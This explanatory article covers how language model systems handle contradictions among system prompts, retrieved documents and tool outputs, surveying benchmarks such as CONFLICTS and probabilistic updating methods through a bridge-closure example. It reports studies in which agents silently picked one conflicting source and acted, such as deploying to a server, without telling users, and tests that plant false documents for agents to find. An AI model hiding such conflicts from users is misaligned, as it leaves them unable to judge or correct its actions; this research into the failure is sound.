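# Handling contradictory retrieved content and tool outputs in language model systems

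## How conflicting text reaches a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. Most products built on such models supply the user's question along with instructions from the company that runs the product, documents from a search engine, and the output of other programs. These texts often disagree with one another, or with what the model would have answered from its training alone. Researchers call this problem knowledge conflict. They study which text a model follows when its inputs disagree, whether the user learns of the disagreement, and how designers can improve both.

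Suppose a driver asks a haulage company's assistant whether a certain bridge is open to lorries today. The company has written in the assistant's instructions that the bridge is open. The assistant searches the web and retrieves a local council notice announcing that the bridge is closed. It then queries a route-planning program, which returns "open". The model has no information about how often any of the three sources is right.

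### The parts of the system

A language model can answer many questions using only the numerical parameters it learned in training. The information it can produce this way is called its *parametric memory*. This memory stops changing when training ends, so it does not include a bridge closure from last week.

Everything else arrives through the *context*. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 guide from the developer of the Claude models, defines context as the set of tokens a model receives when it generates text. A token is a word or a fragment of one, stored as a number. The context usually opens with the *system prompt*, where the operator (whoever runs the product) gives instructions and background. The conversation with the user follows. *Retrieval* adds documents that a search engine or database has matched to the question. A *tool call* adds the output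 of a program. A language model cannot run programs itself, so it writes a request in a set format, and the surrounding software runs the program and pastes the output, or *tool result*, into the context.

In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the arrangement as p(y | q, c; θ), the probability of a response y given a question q and external context c, for a model with parameters θ. The model's memory is in θ, and all the outside material goes into the single term c, including the company's statement about the bridge, the council's notice and the route planner's output.

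### One sequence of tokens

A diagram of such a system would show separate boxes for instructions, documents and tools. The model receives a single sequence of tokens.

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on the harmony format, and its guide to the format describes one way of building that sequence. Each message opens with a marker token, followed by a header naming the message's role, a second marker, the text and a closing marker. The markers are entries in the same vocabulary as ordinary words; the opening one is number 200006. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. (The operator's instructions, usually called the system prompt, go under "developer", and OpenAI keeps "system" for matters such as the current date.) In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model writes a call to a weather function. The software then adds a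 message under the function's name, giving sunshine and a temperature of 20, and runs the model again on the whole sequence. In the bridge case, the sequence would contain the company's instructions, the driver's question, the search request, the council's notice, the call to the route planner and the word "open", in that order.

The markers have an effect only because the model was trained with them, and OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without them. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) lists the markers of several model families, which use entirely different tokens for the same role. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, introduces a dedicated pair of markers for tool outputs. The developers use the pair during training to exclude tool outputs from the loss, the error score that training reduces. The model therefore learns to write text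 that follows from a tool result, but not to write tool results.

Markers identify the slot a text occupies, but the slot has no bearing on whether the text is true and may reveal little about where it came from. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), which proposes a notation for what goes into an agent's context, allows tool results under the user role as well as the tool role. Under the user role, the council's notice would sit between the same markers as the driver's own words.

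Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, studied conflicts between notes saved about a user from earlier sessions and "skill" files, in which a developer sets out standard procedures. Many systems load both, typically as blocks of text in the same region of the context, with nothing to rank one above the other. Pandey gave three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) 52 such contradictions and varied the order of the blocks. When the blocks disagreed on a fact or a procedure, moving the skill file nearer the user's task made all three models more likely to follow it. When they disagreed on the format of the output, the effect was reversed. Block order therefore influenced which server address the models used, even though it is no evidence of which address is current.

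### Where a conflict can lie

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey that later work still follows, sorts conflicts by where the two contradictory claims are located.

A *context-memory conflict* occurs when something in the context contradicts the model's parametric memory. If the training data described the bridge as open, and the model answers "open" when its context holds only the question, then the council's notice contradicts its memory. Xu and colleagues point out that retrieval makes such conflicts inevitable, because new documents do not change the model's parameters. The conflict is often intended, since companies add search to their products because memory goes stale.

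*Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Cheng, Pan and Amiri, 2026) defines a tool-memory conflict as a case where f(q) ≠ f(q; T), meaning that a model f answers the query q one way unaided and another way with a set of tools T. For example, a model may recall a wrong product for two large numbers and then get a different answer from a calculator. The paper counts this as a new category, partly on the grounds that tool outputs stay outside the token sequence unless someone feeds them back in. In the formats described above, the software routinely feeds them back in, so it is simpler to treat the case as a context-memory conflict in which the context comes from a program.

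An *inter-context conflict* is a contradiction between two texts in the context. The bridge example is mainly of this kind, because the council's notice contradicts both the system prompt and the tool result, whatever the model's training data contained.

The last place a conflict can occur is within the model's own memory. In an *intra-memory conflict*, a model given no documents or tool results answers "open" to one wording of the question and "closed" to another. Xu and colleagues trace this to inconsistencies in the training data. Such conflicts have drawn far less attention than the other kinds. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of how models process them internally, found only two notable earlier papers.

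Conflict within a model's memory also makes context-memory conflict harder to measure, because an experimenter has to establish what the memory holds before contradicting it, and this differs from model to model. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked the model each factual question twice without supplying evidence, once open-ended and once as multiple choice, and kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. This filter is sensible, but results from such tests describe only questions on which the model has a settled answer, and a haulage company's assistant also gets questions on which its answer is unsettled.

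### The first experiments

The subject grew out of research on question answering, before chat assistants were common. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model could already answer from a passage and replaced the answer throughout the passage with another name. In one example the United States declares war in April 1917 on Taiwan instead of Germany. They then counted how often the model still gave the original answer (a share p_o of cases) and how often it gave the substitute (p_s), and defined a memorization ratio:

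M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

In one test, the model gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47%, for a ratio of 27% (the original's share of answers that matched either one). The remaining 36% of answers matched neither, so the altered passage also made the model fail on questions it had previously answered correctly. Across versions of one model from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose with size from under 15% to at least 50% on questions like those seen in training. Adding altered passages to the training data reduced the ratio to almost zero.

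In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) repeated the test with a model that read up to 100 passages at once, and the reliance on memory nearly disappeared. When the answer was altered in every passage, the ratio was 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another. They attribute the drop to training. A single retrieved passage contained the answer about half the time at best, which rewards a model for answering from memory, while a set of 100 passages contained it nearly 90% of the time.

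Chen and colleagues also altered only some of the passages, so that the context contradicted itself. With half of the relevant passages changed at random, the model gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25% on the first question set, and 59% and 15% on the second. They interpret this as the model using its memory to choose between the conflicting answers. Part of the gap may come from the use of random names as substitutes, since the preference for the original shrank with more realistic alternatives. The model's confidence did not reliably reflect these changes. On the first question set, its confidence in the correct answer fell in 48% of cases when a quarter of the relevant passages disagreed with the rest, and in 52% when all of them had changed.

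These were small models trained for one task, and the percentages are out of date. Researchers still use the method of planting a false value and counting how often the model returns it. They also still disagree about whether models lean towards memory or context, and *Conflicts in Texts*, a 2025 survey, lists findings on both sides.

### When models search for themselves

In those experiments, the model received the passages once, before it answered. Current systems are often *agents*, which Anthropic defines as models using tools in a loop. The model calls a tool, the result enters the context, and the next call depends on that result. Engineers once fetched all the documents in advance, but now they often give the model file paths, stored queries and links to open as needed.

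A conflict can therefore appear halfway through a task, and Sun and colleagues note that the model's own earlier output can be one side of it. An assumption the agent wrote down at step three may still be in the context at step thirty, next to the search result that refutes it. But some agents replace the history with a summary when the context fills up, and later steps then have no access to any contradiction the summary omits.

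The agent's choices also determine whether a conflict appears at all. If the haulage assistant had called the route planner first, received "open", and stopped because this matched the system prompt, the council's notice would never have entered the context. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests research agents for a related failure. It keeps the task, the truthful records and the search interface fixed, and adds one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer. With that document available, agents did not consistently work through the records. *DeepStress* (2026) also does not supply conflicts in advance. It degrades the documents an agent finds while searching, and distinguishes wrong answers from expressions of uncertainty, missing answers and exhausted search budgets.

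With so many steps, scoring only the final answer doesn't show where a run went wrong. Sun and colleagues therefore score three behaviours separately: whether the agent recognised the conflict before its final turn, whether it then made a new tool call to resolve it, and whether it expressed any doubt when its final answer was wrong. Some of the more accurate agents recognised a conflict but then gave a wrong answer without mentioning it.

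Pandey found that 89% of 1,383 runs disclosed nothing about the contradiction. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to deploy an application, but the saved notes give an old server address and the skill file requires a new one. The agent picks an address and deploys without mentioning the conflict. Where agents acted through a tool call, 98.8% of runs contained no accompanying text. Agents commonly output tool calls without text, so this figure may reflect the output format as much as how agents handle conflict.

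### Three questions

*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. If the question is who holds the office today, answering with that name is faithful to the passage but false. The newer name may be true, but the passage does not support it. If the question is who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct.

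Experiments have differed on which response to count as correct when sources conflict. Longpre and colleagues wanted systems that follow updated documents, so they counted the document's answer, "Taiwan", as correct and the true answer, "Germany", as a failure. Chen and colleagues wanted the model to decline to give a single answer when the passages disagreed. Pandey designated neither source as correct and recorded only which one the agent followed.

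For the bridge, it helps to first read what each source has reported. The company has stated that the bridge is open, the council has announced that it is closed, and the route planner has returned "open". A *claim* is a statement about the world, such as "the bridge is closed", and is either true or false. A *report* is the event of a particular source making a claim, and it took place whether or not the claim is true. All three reports took place, even though the two claims contradict each other.

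Even careful reading may not establish what is true. Two of the three reports support "open", but that majority is weak evidence until someone knows how often each source is right and whether the company took its information from the same route planner.

The system must also decide what to answer or do. A driver with an hour to spare may do best to hear about both the notice and the route planner, then ring the council. An agent that dispatches lorries on its own has to pick a route, but it can pick the detour without establishing whether the bridge is closed. The company is also entitled to give the agent instructions, such as to avoid toll roads, but that doesn't make its statement about the bridge true.

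## Kinds of conflict and the answer each calls for

Two claims contradict each other when they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. A council notice that lists a road as closed and a route planner that shows it as open can both be right if the notice is about next weekend and the planner's answer is about today. To check for a contradiction, a reader first fills in the subject, date and intended meaning that each source left unstated, then asks whether both claims could be true together.

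The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes contradictories, of which exactly one must be true ("She is sitting" and "She is not sitting"), from contraries, which may both be false ("He is happy" and "He is sad"). The definition used here covers both, but the difference matters once a system has rejected one of the claims. Rejecting the claim that a bridge is closed to lorries establishes that it is open to them. But if one page puts the number of countries with same-sex marriage at 37 and another at 38, both could be wrong, so rejecting 37 does not establish 38.

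### Disagreements that only look like contradictions

A vague question can make compatible answers look opposed. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, give the query "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" According to one retrieved page, bus lanes can make the bus faster than driving. According to a study cited in another, driving gets people to work twice as fast in the United States. Cattan and colleagues call answers complementary if a single person could reasonably agree with all of them. These answers qualify because the faster option depends on the city. It is a close call, because the two pages would contradict each other if the first had claimed that buses are faster across the whole United States.

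Shared names cause a similar confusion. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, use the example of "Jordan", who may be a basketball player or a university teacher. If two pages give different birth years for Jordan, the years alone don't show whether the pages contradict each other. The pages may describe two men, in which case there is no contradiction, or one man who took up teaching after retiring from basketball, in which case at least one of the years is wrong.

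A difference in dates does not always explain why two sources disagree. An old count of known exoplanets was right when it was published, and the number has since grown. But suppose a health agency recommended 400 units of vitamin D a day in 2014 and 800 in 2024. Both figures are correct as records of what the agency recommended in each year. A person asking how much to take, however, wants to know how much an adult needs, which presumably has not changed in ten years. As claims about need, the two figures contradict each other, and the later one could be the mistake.

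When two claims differ in precision, it helps to check whether one implies the other. "10 April 1912" implies "April 1912", so two pages that give these dates for the Titanic's departure agree. Neither claim implies the other when one source gives the number of people who have visited the International Space Station as 258 as of May 2022 and another gives it as "over 260". Because 258 is not over 260, the two are compatible only if the second count is later or counts something different, even though it looks like a rounded version of the first.

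Sources can also differ in opinion, and these differences often mix with differences of fact. For the query "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?", Cattan and colleagues show one source reporting that a few small studies found weight loss and lower insulin requirements, a second advising people with diabetes against the diet, and a third calling it an effective treatment for type 2 diabetes. The first two can both be right, since a diet can lower insulin requirements and still be too risky to recommend. The second and third conflict, but partly over how much risk is acceptable, which trial results alone can't settle.

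Comparing claims two at a time also misses some contradictions. "The bridge closes in winds above 50 miles an hour", "the wind is at 60" and "the bridge is open" cannot all be true, though any two of them can. Yang and colleagues call a conflict *inferential* when it emerges only if a reader combines several pieces of evidence. Inferential conflicts were the hardest type in their tests. The best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached the right conclusion 44.3% of the time. GPT-5 scored 43.6% on inferential conflicts and 68.0% on conflicts between dates.

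### A prescribed answer for each type

Cattan and colleagues argue that a system should respond differently depending on why its sources disagree. They sort the results of a search into five types and prescribe a behaviour for each, meant to approximate what a person would do. They then labelled 458 search queries by type to make a benchmark called CONFLICTS.

| Type | How the retrieved answers relate | Example query | Prescribed answer | Queries in CONFLICTS |
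|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | Equivalent, apart from wording or precision | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answer directly, without alternatives or doubt | 161 |
| Complementary information | Different, but one person could accept them all | What is the meaning of CI in police? | Combine the answers, without presenting a debate | 115 |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Incompatible, with sources arguing for different sides | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describe the debate and summarise each side neutrally | 115 |
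| Outdated information | Incompatible because the answer changed over time | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Prefer the current answer; older ones are optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | Incompatible, with at least one source probably false or misleading | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Disregard the inaccurate source | 5 |

("CI" can stand for confidential informant or circle inspector.) "Misinformation" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary use, covering an honest mistake in a television listing as well as a deliberate lie.

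The queries came from five existing collections chosen because their questions tend to produce disagreement, for example because the facts change quickly or the answer depends on place. For most queries, the team ran a Google search and kept the top ten results. They found that the snippets on a results page often leave out what a reader needs. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, and only the full articles showed that these years referred to different events in the company's history. The team therefore extracted the 512-token passage from each page that best matched the query. The benchmark averages 9.2 results per query.

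Two annotators with linguistic training labelled each query independently and then discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the outcome. To reduce their reading, the team showed them an answer that a Gemini model had drawn from each result and told them to treat it as a hint. No annotator chose the "Other" option, which Cattan and colleagues take as a sign that the five types are comprehensive. It may also be because the types are broad, since any incompatible answer that is probably wrong counts as misinformation.

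Cattan and colleagues count 65% of the queries as conflicting, but that includes 115 complementary queries, whose answers one person could accept together. By the definition of contradiction above, the share is 182 of 458, or 40%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often web searches return contradictions, because the mix depends on which queries the team collected.

### How well models classified and answered

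Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best model in the 2025 study, chose the right type 65.3% of the time when given the query, the search results and definitions of the five types. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 60.5%, GPT-4o 59.2%, Gemma 3 27B 53.9% and Qwen 2.5 72B 53.1%. Always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%.

Newer releases have superseded all of these models, but the task is still hard. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test in October 2026 on 406 of the queries, with the original prompt. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 70.0%, which fell to 66.7% when it was allowed to reason for longer. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 61.3% on the same queries. On the full set it scored 60.7%, below its published result, possibly because the hosted model had changed or because the original paper left some settings unspecified. They also tried 11 *decision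 models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer in a single step without writing any text. These scored between 50.0% and 67.0% and cost much less to run.

Models may not depend on publication dates to recognize that a source is outdated. When Khatri and colleagues removed every date, accuracy did not change significantly for any model. They suggest that models rely on conflicting values and on phrases such as "former" and "as of". Such phrases would help with a page that mentions its own age, but not with one that calls an old figure "current".

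CONFLICTS has too few cases of misinformation to test detection, so Khatri and colleagues made some by taking 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewriting one source for each to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52.1% of the altered sets and 3.1% of the originals as misinformation. It labelled 71.9% of the altered sets as something other than "no conflict", so in about a fifth of them it detected a conflict but attributed it to another cause. This mistake matters because, under the taxonomy, a system that takes a planted falsehood for one side of a debate should present it neutrally beside the truth.

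Cattan and colleagues also had models write answers, and used another model to judge whether each answer followed the behaviour prescribed for that type of conflict. Its judgements matched people's on 89% of a sample of 100. With an ordinary prompt, between 59% and 68% of answers complied, depending on the model. Having the model predict the type first, then answer with that prediction in its prompt, raised compliance by 9 points on average. Asking for the type and the answer together helped less on average. Supplying the type chosen by annotators raised compliance by 24 points.

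The results by type for Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a version that reasons before answering, show where the improvement came from:

| Compliance with the prescribed behaviour (%) | Ordinary prompt | With predicted type | With annotators' type |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information and misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
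| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

With predicted types, nearly all the gain came from contested questions, where the model would otherwise present only one side or lean heavily towards it. The extra step made it slightly worse on queries without a conflict. Thinking about the conflict changed how the model presented what it had found but did not make its answers more accurate. On queries with a single right answer, this model included that answer 90.8% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 89.0% with a predicted type.

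Even the gain in presentation is uncertain. When Khatri and colleagues repeated this part with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 87.9% of its answers complied under the ordinary prompt, against 65.7% in the original study, a difference they attribute to a more generous judge. Predicted types raised the figure to 91.6%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the same answers scored 91.1% without a type and 89.7% with a predicted one, a difference that chance could explain. The annotators' types helped under both judges, by 7.4 and 5.7 points, but this is partly because the prompt that supplied the type also described the behaviour the judge was marking. The result shows that models can follow the rule for a type once they have it, not that the rule is a good one.

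### Does each type have one right answer?

Trained reviewers can apply the taxonomy fairly consistently. *From Evidence to Judgment* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used the same five types to build a new benchmark, and its reviewers agreed on the type 95% of the time, and 83% of the time on a separate set of training examples. They agreed less on whether an answer had followed the rule for the conflict type. Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.67 between people and 0.41 between people and a panel of judge models.

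Researchers also disagree about what the rules should be. Cattan and colleagues don't count a difference in precision as a conflict and want one direct answer. Yang and colleagues treat it as a separate type of conflict and want a summary that covers the different levels of detail and explains that they are compatible. The direct answer is surely better for a ship's departure date. But if one diagnosis names a syndrome and another names the infection behind it, a doctor may well want both. For vague questions, Cattan and colleagues acknowledge that a system could ask users what they meant, but they preferred a combined answer because they wanted one approach for all types of conflict. However, a user who asks for the largest airport and means the largest by area gains little from a paragraph on passenger numbers.

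Giving each query a single label is also a simplification, because ten search results can include an outdated page, two sides of a real debate and an error. *Consensus or Conflict?* introduces the NatConfQA benchmark, which instead labels every pair of answers, so it can show when only some of a question's valid answers conflict.

A greater difficulty is that people can disagree about which type a conflict is. Yang and colleagues separate outdated information from misinformation by asking whether each piece of evidence was true at its own time. By that rule, the 2014 vitamin D recommendation is misinformation if 400 units was never enough. Most people would instead call it outdated, because it was an official guideline that better research later replaced. The label makes little practical difference here, because a system would favour the 2024 figure either way. It would matter if the newer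 recommendation were the mistaken one, because a rule to prefer recent information would then select the error.

Cattan and colleagues' example of misinformation is also debatable. One source gives 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, and they count this as false because the season premiered on 4 April. But another retrieved source gives 30 May as the day the season ended. If the first source meant the day the whole season became available, the two dates describe different events and the answers are complementary. This reading is a little strained, and the annotators probably chose correctly, but they had to guess what the writer meant by "released".

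The choice of label matters more when a source could be either misinformation or a minority research finding. Suppose a search on a drug returns nine trials that found no benefit and one small trial that found some. A system that labels this as conflicting research outcomes will summarise the small trial neutrally alongside the others, while one that labels it as misinformation will leave the small trial out. Choosing between the labels requires judging whether the small trial is wrong, which is close to the question the user asked. The taxonomy helps with presenting the evidence only after someone has made that judgement. Mishra and colleagues warn that their labels describe the supplied evidence, not the truth about the world. Khatri and colleagues note that cheap automatic labelling could be used to suppress minority viewpoints.

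Experts who label misinformation also have trouble with this boundary. In *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), a study of cancer misinformation on Reddit, two expert annotators disagreed over posts that could be asking about a false claim or asserting it, over personal experiences and alternative treatments, and over where to draw the line based on the evidence. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), annotators sorted climate claims by the narrative behind them. They split over a scientifically accurate statement because its hashtag hinted at a misleading one. Some wanted to label what the post stated, and others what its author seemed to intend. Two other people had to settle 16.6% of the claims. These were social media posts, and experts may disagree less about the pages a search engine ranks highest, but choosing the wrong rule does the most harm in borderline cases.

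A conflict type is best understood as a hypothesis about why the sources disagree. In the bridge example, the council's notice may be old, the route planner may be wrong, or the closure may apply only to lorries above a certain weight, and each possibility points to a different type. Inferring the cause without knowing the sources' track records is a separate problem. A system does not have to commit to one type. In the test with planted errors, most decision models rarely ranked misinformation as the most likely type, but they generally gave it a higher probability when a false source was present. Khatri and colleagues suggest acting on that probability at a lower threshold.

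The wording of an answer can also make the choice of label matter less. An answer that says "Nine trials found no benefit, and one small trial found some" instead of "The drug has no benefit" is accurate even if the small trial turns out to be right.

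## Conditioning on a claim and conditioning on a report

Probability theory has a standard way of taking something as given. The *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B's probability that falls on cases where A also holds:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Suppose a bridge is closed to lorries on 10 days in every 100, and 8 of those 10 days are windy. The probability that a day is windy given that the bridge is closed is 0.08/0.10, or 0.8. *Conditioning* on B means replacing every probability P(A) with P(A | B) after learning B.

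The formula divides by P(B), so it works only when P(B) is above zero. The probability of "the bridge is open and the bridge is not open" is zero. This follows from the axioms that Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1933, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* sets out. Probabilities are never negative, the full set of possibilities has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. No possibility makes a contradiction true, so adding one to the full set leaves the total at 1, and the contradiction's probability must be 0. Conditioning any claim on it therefore gives 0/0.

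Conditioning on the two claims one at a time doesn't help. After a system conditions on "the bridge is open", the probability that the bridge is closed is zero, so the system cannot condition on the second claim.

A language model produces an answer anyway. Ye and colleagues use the same vertical bar when they write a model's response as p(y | q, c; θ), but their c is a sequence of tokens. The network can compute scores for the next token after any sequence, even one whose sentences could not all be true. So the model will answer the driver's question, but if both texts count as true, there is no correct probability for its answer to match.

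Conditioning on reports avoids this problem. "The council announced that the bridge is closed" and "the route planner returned 'open'" can both be true, because either source could be mistaken. Their joint probability is above zero, so P(open | both reports) is defined. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training method based on replacing the possibly false claim X with the fact that source S asserted X.

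### The odds rule

The *odds* on an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. Let R be a report about the bridge. The definition of conditional probability gives

P(open | R) = P(R | open) × P(open) / P(R)

and the same holds with "closed" in place of "open". Dividing one equation by the other removes P(R):

P(open | R) / P(closed | R) = [P(open) / P(closed)] × [P(R | open) / P(R | closed)]

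The last factor is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the report is if the bridge is open than if it is closed. With three reports, the calculation needs the probability of all three together, first if the bridge is open and then if it is closed. When the sources' errors are independent, each of these is the product of three separate probabilities. Independence here means that, on days when the bridge is in a given state, a mistake by one source makes a mistake by another neither more nor less likely. The rule is then:

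posterior odds = prior odds × the product of the likelihood ratios

We assume for now that the source has the same probability r of being right whether the bridge is open or closed. Its report of "open" then has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r), and its report of "closed" has a ratio of (1 − r)/r. If the reliability r is 0.5, both ratios are 1 and neither report changes the probability that the bridge is open.

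Suppose the council has a reliability of 0.9, the route planner 0.7 and the system prompt 0.6, and the bridge is as likely to be open as closed before any report arrives.

| Report | Reliability | Likelihood ratio for "open" | Odds on "open" so far | Probability of "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1 | 0.50 |
| Council: closed | 0.9 | 1/9 | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| Route planner: open | 0.7 | 7/3 | 7/27 | 0.21 |
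| System prompt: open | 0.6 | 3/2 | 7/18 | 0.28 |

A majority vote would give "open", by two to one. The odds rule gives "closed" a probability of 0.72, because the two "open" reports have a combined ratio of 7/2 for "open" and the council's report has a ratio of 9 for "closed". The vote and the rule would agree if the council's reliability were below 7/9, or about 0.78. They would also agree if all three sources were equally reliable, because with an even prior the rule reduces to counting reports.

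The prior matters as much as the reports. If the bridge is open on 19 days in 20, the prior odds are 19, the posterior odds are about 7.4, and the probability of "open" is 0.88. Few drivers would ignore an official closure notice on that basis, and rightly so. The mistake is assuming that the council errs equally often in both directions, which means that it announces a false closure on one open day in ten. Suppose instead that it posts a notice on 90% of closed days and 1% of open days. Its notice then favours "closed" by a ratio of 90, and with the same prior and the same two "open" reports, the probability of "open" is 0.42.

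### Virtual evidence and Jeffrey conditioning

Philosophers and computer scientists studied uncertain evidence long before language models existed. Two of their methods are useful here because they differ on what a system should do with a figure such as "70% likely to be open".

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey objected that ordinary conditioning requires a sentence of which one has become certain, and that experience often supplies none. Jeffrey, in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, takes an example from Diaconis and Zabell in which someone plays a record of an actor reading Shakespeare. The listener knows that the actor is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of about 0.5. On hearing the voice, the listener raises Gielgud to about 0.9, but could not describe the features of the voice that justified the change. *Jeffrey conditioning* starts from these new probabilities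 and works out what follows for any other claim H, such as that the actor loved Vivien Leigh:

q(H) = q(Olivier) × p(H | Olivier) + q(Gielgud) × p(H | Gielgud)

Here p stands for the old probabilities and q for the new ones. The formula is correct exactly when the experience did not change the conditional probabilities, so that the probability of H given Olivier is the same before and after the record. Jeffrey calls this condition rigidity.

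Jeffrey writes that "the senses are not telegraph lines" on which the world sends sentences to condition on. A language model's context is much closer to a telegraph line, since everything in it arrives as text. A system built on a language model can nearly always find a sentence to condition on, such as "the search returned a page headed with the council's name that contains the word 'closed'". But it usually lacks the probability that this sentence would be true on a day when the bridge is open.

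The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed *virtual evidence*, which describes uncertain evidence by its likelihood ratio. Goldszmidt and Pearl (2013), in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, a paper that dates from 1992, write the ratio for a claim φ as

λ(φ) = P(Obs | φ) / P(Obs | not φ)

where Obs is an observation that nobody has spelled out. They then multiply the prior odds on φ by λ(φ). This is the odds rule with the report left unnamed.

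Goldszmidt and Pearl choose between Jeffrey conditioning and virtual evidence by what the person supplying the figure has taken into account. An "all things considered" figure is what the final belief should be, so it is handled with Jeffrey conditioning. A "nothing else considered" figure is how far this one piece of evidence should shift belief, so it is handled as virtual evidence. In their example, a host believes that if Mary comes to a party, Bill will stay at home. Mary is very well dressed, so the host expects her and not Bill. Someone then passes on a strong hunch that Bill will come. If the informant hasn't seen Mary's dress, the hunch only offsets the earlier evidence, and the host is again unsure about both guests. If the informant already knows everything the host knows, the host should adopt the hunch as the final belief and conclude that Mary will stay away.

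Suppose the council's notice has lowered the probability that the bridge is open to 0.10, and the route planner returns "open, 70%". Jeffrey conditioning sets the new probability to 0.70. Virtual evidence multiplies the odds of 1/9 by 7/3, which gives a probability of 0.21. Jeffrey conditioning makes sense if the planner's operator has already seen the notice and allowed for it. Otherwise it discards the council's evidence.

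The order of the reports also matters if the system treats each one as a final verdict. Taking the planner's "open, 70%" and then the council's "closed, 90%" leaves the probability of "open" at 0.10, while the reverse order leaves it at 0.70. Virtual evidence gives 0.21 either way, because it multiplies likelihoods, and the order of multiplication makes no difference. This is a practical advantage, since Pandey found that models followed different texts when the same blocks appeared in a different order.

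*The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) describes Jeffrey's rule as a correction to a new state of affairs and Pearl's rule as a way to factor new evidence into existing beliefs. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) explains that Jeffrey's rule requires the probability of the fact given the evidence, while Pearl's rule, which uses virtual evidence, requires the probability of the evidence given the fact. Confusing the two can change the result greatly. A small survey in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) found limited consensus among specialists on how to update.

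The dispute is over what the figure means, because the arithmetic of one method can reproduce the other's result. For example, virtual evidence with a ratio of 21 would move a probability from 0.10 to 0.70. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, analyse and unify the two methods. If a tool's workings are unknown, it is usually safer to read its figure as "nothing else considered". A route planner, for instance, rarely receives the system prompt or the other search results, so its figure usually cannot reflect them.

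Virtual evidence also lets a system handle contradictory claims without recording who made them. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* compares two options: enlarging the set of possibilities until the evidence is certain, or keeping the original set and attaching likelihood ratios to the uncertain evidence. With the same ratios, both give the same probability for "open". The larger set takes more work, but unlike a bare ratio, it can represent facts about the reports themselves, such as whether one source copied another.

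### The argument for source attribution

The argument for reasoning from reports instead of claims is that the odds rule gives the right probability for the claim if the system identifies each report and its source correctly and has the correct probability of each report both when the claim is true and when it is false. The sources must also err independently, and the system must have taken account of how the reports reached it.

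The weaker conclusion that a conditional probability exists requires only that the system's prior give the combination of reports a probability above zero. The premises determine whether that probability is reliable, and all of them are open to objection.

Systems often misread reports. The calculation may use a search snippet, a summary or a sentence extracted by another model, and a notice that the bridge will close next weekend can become "the bridge is closed". Suppose the extraction step reverses 5% of the council's notices at random. The recorded version is right with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, so its likelihood ratio falls from 9 to about 6.1, and the probability of "open" in the three-source example rises from 0.28 to 0.36. Bengio and colleagues accept that such errors will occur and recommend greater uncertainty or abstention where safety depends on the answer.

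A system can also condition on an event it is more certain of. The University of Washington's *Adding Evidence*, a course slide on probabilistic networks, describes someone who is unsure whether an alarm went off but certain they heard an alarm-like sound. For a language model system, the corresponding event is that particular characters appeared in its context. The likelihoods then account for any misreading by the extraction step, along with the council's own mistakes.

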